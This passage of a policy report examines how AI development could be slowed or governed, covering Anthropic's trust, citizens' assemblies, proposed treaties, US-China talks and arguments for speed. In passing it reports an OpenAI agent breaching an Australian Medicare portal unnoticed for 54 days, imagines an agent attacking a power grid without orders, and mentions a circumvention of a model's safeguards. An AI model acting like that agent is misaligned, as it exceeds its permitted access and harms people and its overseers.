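A single vacancy is enough to end the Trust's majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. If the three remaining Trust directors had voted against the other three during those months, the chief executive would have broken the tie, so they could not have outvoted Amodei and his allies. The board committees that the White House Accord relies on have the same weakness, because their independence depends on who fills them.

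The rules for overriding the Trust are less clear. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that shareholders could take those powers away when they mattered most. loops found no override provision in the company's September certificate and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

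Some override makes sense because trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or eccentric, and no electorate could remove them. But employees forced out OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's employees may now be able to do the same by voting. They and the founders also have a lot to gain from speed. Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion.

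A long delay would also be expensive for the company. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year after September 30. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford some months of slower growth. But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Trustees who tried to slow that down would be opposing the plan investors had just paid for.

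### Citizens chosen by lot

The other way to find people who don't profit from speed is to pick them at random. The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite a random sample of the population, then choose from those who accept so that the members match the country in age, sex, region and so on. Members hear from experts and campaigners on each side and can question them. They talk in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating, then vote on recommendations. The assembly then disbands, so members don't have to protect a career or seek reappointment.

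Random selection represents large groups reliably but often misses small ones. If 5 per cent of the population holds a view, a random group of 99 has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. If 1 per cent holds it, the chance is 37 per cent. An assembly can therefore tell a government what ordinary people think once they have studied a question, but it needs witnesses to speak for small minorities and specialists.

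Ireland has the best-known example of an assembly whose advice became law. Its constitution had banned almost all abortion since 1983, and politicians were reluctant to reopen the question. Parliament gave it to 99 citizens and a judge, who spent five weekends on it between November 2016 and April 2017. Of the members who voted, 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion for any reason, further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee studied the report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to lift the ban. The new law took effect in January 2019.

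The assembly could only give advice, but its advice mattered because parliament had to respond to it and voters made the final decision. Voters don't always agree. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments that followed from a later assembly on gender equality, after the government had changed the wording its members proposed.

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have mostly run consultations, which are quicker and commit them to less. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran one called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The two lists, the public's and the company's own, shared about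 half their ideas. Anthropic trained a small model on each, and the one trained on the public's list did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

That result is encouraging, but it came from people voting on short sentences without any briefing or discussion. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it, with help from the model and a few outside experts, and that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it.

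OpenAI's record is similar. In 2023 it paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025 the company changed some of its published rules for model behaviour after asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers. This is probably the best recent example of public input changing a developer's rules, although OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

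Meta has come closest to real deliberation. In 2022 it had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups, and it held smaller forums on generative AI in the next two years. Anthropic has reached the most people, using an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. None of these exercises asked citizens whether a developer should slow down.

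### Whether citizens could decide in time

The Irish vote came 18 months after the members' first weekend on abortion, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. Landemore therefore proposes a process with three speeds. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would first ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do, producing a draft global constitution within months. People in online groups with AI facilitators would then debate and correct the draft. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could replace the earlier text.

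Citizens could save more time by not judging individual models. They are best suited to questions that change slowly, such as how large a chance of disaster is acceptable and who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. An assembly could have decided in advance what a regulator should do with a verdict as uncertain as METR's, and the regulator could then have applied that decision in a day.

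Organisers can steer an assembly through the question they set and the experts they invite. Ireland's assembly limited this by publishing its papers and broadcasting its expert sessions, so that campaigners on both sides could complain about bias in time for the organisers to correct it. AI makes the problem worse, because a model that summarises millions of opinions could skew the summary towards its own leanings. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. She suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of the positions dropped along the way, but she admits that a few companies would still control all the models. A stronger safeguard in her proposal is that people check the draft in later stages.

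A consultation run through chatbots would also miss everyone who doesn't use one, including many of the people who most dislike AI. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on them and corrected this. This offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks time is short, since American women waited more than 130 years after the constitution was drafted for a national right to vote. A global lottery would be fairer. *Designing Governance for Transformative AI*, by Duettmann and Erkers (2024), describes a proposed body that would convene a representative sample of humanity whenever a government or company needed one. But a random hundred people would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and only four Americans, and it is hard to imagine the US government letting them decide how fast American companies may go. Governments would be much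 more likely to listen to a national assembly, though it would have less claim to speak for humanity.

The most damaging objection is that companies and governments can ask for advice and then ignore it. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the Declaration, but governments that violate it face some consequences. She also thinks states that refuse to take part could lose access to joint research and chips. That threat might work on a small country, but it is less likely to work on the United States, which leads in the research and designs the best chips.

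Ireland's experience suggests asking for commitments before the assembly meets. A legislature could promise to vote on each recommendation by a fixed date or to put the main one to a referendum. A company could let citizens make an appointment instead of asking for their opinion. For example, Anthropic's trustees currently choose their own successors, but they could let a panel of randomly chosen citizens fill one of the five seats.

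## International limits and joint projects

A trustee, a regulator or a panel of citizens can hold back developers only in its own country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing to restrain developers elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Some people conclude that every country has to stop. Others want rival governments to start with small agreements and build up to larger ones, or to build the most capable AI together so that nobody is left to race against.

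### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. They have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that ability without risking that destruction, so the treaty would limit training runs, chips and research instead.

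| Size of training run, in operations | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10²³, on a model that already exists | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing capacity outside a monitored building than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could secretly pass the lower threshold within days, but would need two years to reach the upper one. The times in the last column assume that the chips run nonstop at full speed.

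The upper threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Developers therefore couldn't repeat some training runs they completed long ago, though they could keep using their existing models. Scher and colleagues set the number low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous.

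The limits on research are the most controversial part of the treaty. The reason for them is that better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², and 16 chips could train it in nine days. A single idea can also bring about two years of progress at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think the treaty would fail without a ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations.

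The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council would need consensus to act, and either country could veto changes proposed by the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency, the head of that staff could tighten a threshold alone, but only for 30 days. The council would also approve surprise inspections, so either country could apparently refuse one on its own soil, leaving the other to rely on its spies and satellites.

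Countries that stayed out of the treaty would get no advanced AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use stronger means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues model much of the text on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most people count that treaty as a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs, but Scher and colleagues hold their own to a much higher standard because they think one superintelligence anywhere would be about as dangerous as a full nuclear war.

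They don't expect governments to sign all this soon, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions as political support grows, as arms control has usually developed. The drawback is that more chips spread around the world in the meantime, and governments have longer to build secret data centres.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, though the treaty would still allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States would give up its lead. Inspectors could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply to this last objection that, without a treaty, between one and ten people would control the most powerful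 technology in history. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but less so if it is a distant prospect, because people would then accept surveillance now to protect against something that might never happen.

The proposal may also be out of date. It concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous model. They wrote in November 2025 that if a model could already automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more intrusive. By August 2026, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had almost doubled the pace of the company's research. If that counts as automating much of AI research, inspectors would have to examine the everyday work of data centres as well as their training runs.

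### The political demand for a ban

Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, alliances and export controls.

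The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition, close to the one in the draft treaty, covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already meet this second definition. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the law could remove products that hundreds of millions of people already use as well as stop future systems.

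Another weakness is that the pause would bind American developers from the start, while agreements with other countries would come later, if at all. Setting up a department and writing its first rules could easily take as long as the entire American lead over China. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

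Team Human, a campaign led by popular online video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" in *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. It wants governments to track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and to have a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, will deliver the statement's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators advertise more than 300 million subscribers in total, although many people presumably subscribe to several of their channels.

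The campaign says it demands only that governments slow AI down, but its plan also endorses the 2025 call for a prohibition. A slowdown would still let developers reach superintelligence, only later, while a prohibition would stop them until scientists and the public agreed. The vagueness probably helps the campaign collect signatures, but negotiators would have to choose between the two policies.

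### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The last part of Amodei's plan is to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises how he ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users make them. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

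The ban is the easiest because neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a terrorist obtains a pathogen. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives some reason for caution, since it had no inspections and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme ever known. But the Soviet Union wanted those weapons for its own army, and a government has much less reason to break a promise to keep them away from terrorists.

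Shared tests are harder because governments want some of the abilities that the tests would measure. With a good test of hacking ability, each side would learn what the other's models could do to its power stations. The two governments might agree to test for biological dangers first, because they have less to hide there.

Amodei argues that using a speed limit to slow AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would make AI much safer while giving up "relatively little strategic advantage". A simple calculation supports him. If one country is seven months ahead and both halve their speed, the follower needs 14 months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead doubles in time and stays the same in capability. But the leader keeps its advantage only if the limit slows both countries. A limit high enough to slow only the leader would let the follower catch up. American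 negotiators would therefore want a low limit, while Chinese negotiators would want a high one or one that applied only to the most capable models.

Amodei compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each country with its deterrent. The first such agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile. A limit on the number of new AI generations would likewise leave developers free to make each one bigger.

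A deeper difference is that nuclear arsenals have a point of sufficiency, and nobody knows whether AI does. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred missiles, which is why both superpowers could accept a cap. If a country that comes second in AI by three months is still safe, it loses little by agreeing to slow development. But if the winner could disarm everyone else, each side would want to be first almost regardless of the risks, and a treaty that kept the follower in second place would lock in its defeat.

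### Building it together

A joint project would address the cause of the race, because countries that share a model have no reason to beat one another to it. How well this works depends on who owns the model, who votes on its use and what happens to those outside the project. Advocates have drawn on two existing organisations and proposed at least one new one.

| | CERN | Intelsat | Multinational AGI Consortium |
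|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | European physics laboratory, founded in 1954 | Satellite network, founded in 1964 | 2023 proposal for a single AI laboratory |
| Who owns the result | The laboratory, which publishes its findings | Members, in proportion to their investment | The consortium |
| How votes work | One per state | In proportion to investment, with a cap on the largest member from 1973 | No fixed formula |
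| What outsiders get | The published research | The right to buy the service | Ordinary, narrower AI, but no right to build advanced systems |
| Whether others may compete | Yes | Yes, though members had to consult first | No |

Hassabis called in 2025 for a "CERN for AGI", in which researchers from many countries would work together on the last steps. CERN is a good example of rivals sharing expensive equipment, and its founding convention bars military work. But its habit of publishing would be dangerous for AI. CERN gave away the software of the World Wide Web in 1993, to everyone's benefit, but a laboratory couldn't safely give away the weights of a very capable model. Funding would also be a problem, since CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic alone has about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in a single year. And because CERN doesn't stop anyone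 else from building a particle collider, a laboratory like it would be another competitor in the AI race and wouldn't stop the others.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a better guide, because advanced AI, like satellites, will have mostly commercial uses. The United States was far enough ahead in space to build a network alone, but it chose to bring in its allies, who supplied money and customers and had less reason to build competing systems. Comsat, the American member, began with 61 per cent of the shares and votes. It could block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 per cent. Later agreements, in force from 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

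American allies have even more to offer in AI. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. The allies could trade this position for a share of the model. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of the Cold War and set up a rival network, Intersputnik. Having two satellite networks was harmless, but separate American and Chinese AI projects would be a race between governments, with fewer competitors though perhaps more hostility.

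The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, is the only one of the three designed to end the race. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of what the consortium built. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this. Scher and colleagues doubt that an international laboratory would be any better than a company at making superintelligence safe, so they would halt development first, though they list a carefully monitored global project among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

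### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, an American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a national plant was making fuel or weapons, but if no country was allowed such a plant, they would only have to find one to prove a violation. The same reasoning is an argument for a single AI project, because any other very large training run would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

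Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added automatic punishment for violators and said no country could veto it. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, and its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then set up controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans and their friends would have held most of the votes. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. The United Nations commission approved Baruch's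 plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin might have refused any plan, since his scientists were already working on a bomb and his spies were supplying them with American designs. Even so, an AI project would face both disputes. If Chinese developers had to open their data centres before American ones shared their models, China would be in the position the Soviet Union was in. The staged approach could reduce this problem by having the two sides exchange smaller concessions in turn. Scher and colleagues would give both powers a veto. That answers Gromyko's complaint, but an offender could then block any joint response, which was Baruch's concern. Each country could still act alone, roughly as it can without a treaty.

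### One owner for the most capable AI

The main objection to a joint project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies can at least expose one another's failures, and customers and governments can switch between them. A consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would have no competitor, and whoever gained control of it might be impossible to remove. People who fear a single dominant company have little reason to prefer such a consortium, especially if some of its members are dictatorships.

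Advocates offer several safeguards. Hassabis would separate building from inspection by pairing his proposed laboratory with a body like the IAEA. Intelsat capped votes so that a majority owner could not decide everything. Its first agreement was also explicitly temporary, so partners who disliked Comsat's 61 per cent share knew they could renegotiate it within a few years. A joint AI project could also begin with a temporary agreement, although members would have to agree on what would happen to the model if renegotiation failed.

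Engineers could also split the key that unlocks the model's weights. If five countries each held a part and any three parts were enough, no two countries could use the model by themselves, and no two could prevent the others from using it. If all five parts were needed, any one country could shut the project down. Splitting the key protects a stored copy well but does less for a model in daily use, because the computers that run it have to hold the unlocked weights.

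The location of the data centres may matter more than any of these safeguards, because a government could seize a data centre on its territory by force, whatever the voting rules. Spreading the computers over several countries would make a seizure less decisive, but it would also give more governments a copy of the model to steal. The safeguards work best among countries that already trust one another fairly well, but those countries least need a joint project to stop them racing.

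### What governments have set up so far

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 members and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs chose not to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

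The panel also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A limit agreed only by the other 191 members of the United Nations would therefore have little effect on frontier AI development. Many of them also have other priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to continue after that.

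In November 2024, the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, formed a network of their AI safety institutes, the government teams that test advanced models. The institutes have tested models together and found that small differences in method could change the results, which is useful to know before writing a common test into a treaty. But the network can't order a developer to do anything, and China isn't a member.

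The United States and China are forming separate international groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Neither is designed to slow AI down, and each could make a global agreement harder to reach if its members come to see joining as taking sides.

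After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is a modest version of Amodei's second rung, since each side would still run its own tests. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to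 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump doesn't seem to want to go much further. At the same gathering, he opposed global rules that might limit AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi has less to lose from his position, because a slowdown would mostly hold back the leading country.

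The warning channel is still worth having. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. An AI agent that attacked a Chinese power grid without orders could look like an American attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

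The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. OpenAI had no record of its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal for 54 days. If the server had been in Beijing, American officials would have had nothing to report during that time, and Chinese investigators might well have found the breach first.

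## The case for speed, competition and adaptation

Every institution described so far takes time to work, and opponents of slowing AI development think that time is too valuable to give up. They have four different reasons, which politicians and investors often treat as one. Delay keeps cures and income from people who need them. A slower United States may lose its lead to China. Competition may protect the public better than rules that the leading companies help to write. Society's institutions may need more attention than the models do. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest, and some of them undermine one another.

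### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease or the effects of old age. If advanced AI would bring cures, building it later means that some people die who could have been saved. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a third of all deaths, and that delaying AI by a year delays those cures by as long. About 20 million more people would then die because of the delay, or one in 400 of those alive today. Someone who counts only people alive today, and counts each death equally, should accept the delay only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

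The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, a one-year delay in that growth would leave output about 1 per cent lower in every later year than it would have been, a loss of at least $300 billion a year.

The estimate of lives lost depends heavily on the assumption that cures would arrive a full year later. Clinical trials account for most of the time needed to develop a drug, and researchers could keep using existing models during a slowdown, so the true delay may be much shorter. The argument would be weaker still if better models had little effect on the number of approved treatments. Amodei also isn't proposing to stop. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, quotes his assurance that "progress will still seem fast".

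Even very fast growth doesn't justify much risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year, that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, and that they are moderately averse to risk. Under these assumptions, if AI were certain to wipe out humanity eventually, it would be worth developing only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. Incomes would double every two years and eight months, but with that much aversion to risk, an extra dollar is worth only about a third as much to someone whose income has doubled. Further growth would therefore soon add little to people's welfare compared with what extinction would take away.

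Advocates of pacing can also estimate how much spending the danger justifies. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. An earlier draft by Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

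Jones calculates how much to spend on safety, though, and a government could spend that money without delaying AI. The same $10 million per life also applies to each patient who dies waiting for a cure. His figures show that a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal, but they don't show that delay is a good way to achieve it. If a year's delay lowered the risk by a full percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, compared with the 20 million lost by waiting. A reduction of a tenth of a point would save only about 8 million, fewer than the delay would lose.

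The answer also depends on whether future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if they do, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive now. In an online discussion of it, one reader defended this narrower view by saying that people are having fewer children and that politics is almost entirely about the living. But the fact that people neglect future generations doesn't show that they are right to do so. *The standard case for delaying AI* raises a stranger objection to delay, that AI systems which displaced humanity might go on to build a valuable civilisation of their own, though few people who fear extinction will see that as a reason to hurry.

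### The lead over China

The day after Amodei published his September essay, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that winning would help address the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing the lead a threat to national security. Trump has also called the companies' fears "a hoax", but the argument about China doesn't depend on dismissing them, because a government that took the danger seriously might still prefer to face it with the best models on its own side.

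This is one reason the administration prefers self-policing to regulation. The other is that developers already set their own pace. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He added that companies have a selfish reason to be careful, because one whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face huge liability claims. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that worried companies could simply stop, and that the government had enough tools to deal with unsafe technology. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), along with Trump's announcement of an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control.

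The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, then Anthropic can't either, because OpenAI would overtake it. Yet the administration treats only the race between companies as a matter of choice. Sacks could point out that the country keeps its lead over China when one American company passes another, but the public is no safer if a careful company holds back a dangerous model and a competitor builds it instead. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that reducing the harm would take liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, because the public suffers the harm.

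How much of the lead a slowdown would use up depends on its size. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If Chinese developers kept up their present pace while American ones slowed down, the lead would last this long:

| American slowdown | Six-month lead lasts | Nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
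| 7 per cent (a 14-day wait in each 180-day cycle) | About 7 years | About 10 years |
| A quarter | 2 years | 3 years |
| A half | 1 year | 18 months |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 9 months |

The argument about China is therefore strong against a one-sided pause but weak against a short wait before a company uses each new model. It would be weaker still if the American lead came mainly from better access to chips, or if Chinese developers depended on copying American models and so would slow down too.

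Amodei wants to protect America's lead by tightening chip controls. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Such controls could let American developers slow down without being overtaken, but they also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China.

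China might still agree to slow down. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Trump told reporters he hadn't wanted to do much with China because the United States was ahead, so he may be harder to persuade than Xi. In December, Amodei said the United States should pause only if China did too. *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he put the chances at "very low" but thought "we should try".

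### Rivals, open models and capture

Other opponents of slowing worry more about the power of Anthropic and OpenAI than about China. When developers compete, customers who distrust one can move to another, and rivals have a reason to look for each other's faults. Models with published weights spread power further, because anyone with enough hardware can run and study them. Foreign customers lost Claude Fable 5 overnight when the American government's order took it offline in June, whereas an open model on their own computers would have kept working.

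Rules can weaken this protection if a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking this. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the case in more detail in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a start-up with ten employees couldn't cope with complex rules, and that limits on open models would drive their users to companies like Anthropic. He compares Amodei's proposals to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

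A review that costs $20 million a year takes 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $5 billion and 20 per cent at one with sales of $100 million. The large company may sincerely think the review is worthwhile, but it also gains when the small one gives up.

American aviation shows how far regulatory capture can go. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. It admitted no new major airlines in those 40 years. Flights within California, where the board had no authority over fares, often cost about half as much as interstate flights of similar length. Congress then ended the board's control of routes and fares but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. So a safety regulator doesn't need the power to decide how many companies may compete, and legislators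 could create an AI regulator without it.

Revenue thresholds would exempt Miller's start-up from most of the AI rules now in force or under discussion. His argument applies better to a large company that publishes its models' weights. Regulators would probably be stricter with such a company because they couldn't correct a mistaken approval after the weights are published.

The fear of capture would look exaggerated if new companies kept reaching the frontier after the rules took effect. The claim that rivals expose one another's faults is also open to doubt. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, but Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic as well as a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic found other incidents in their own records. Competition gave customers a choice of models in those cases but didn't uncover the faults.

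Anyone who values both open models and America's lead over China will eventually have to choose between them, because Chinese developers can download open American models too.

### Adapting instead of slowing

The remaining argument is that AI will change the world, but that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made this argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which introduced STABL, a new nonprofit research organisation. They still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

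Kapoor and colleagues reject two common views. The first is that superintelligence will sweep aside every obstacle, so nothing matters as much as how and when it arrives. They find this view both among AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and among critics who see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People who hold the second view treat existing professions, laws and organisations as fixed and try to fit AI around them. They are good at finding what holds AI back, but they may end up defending those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

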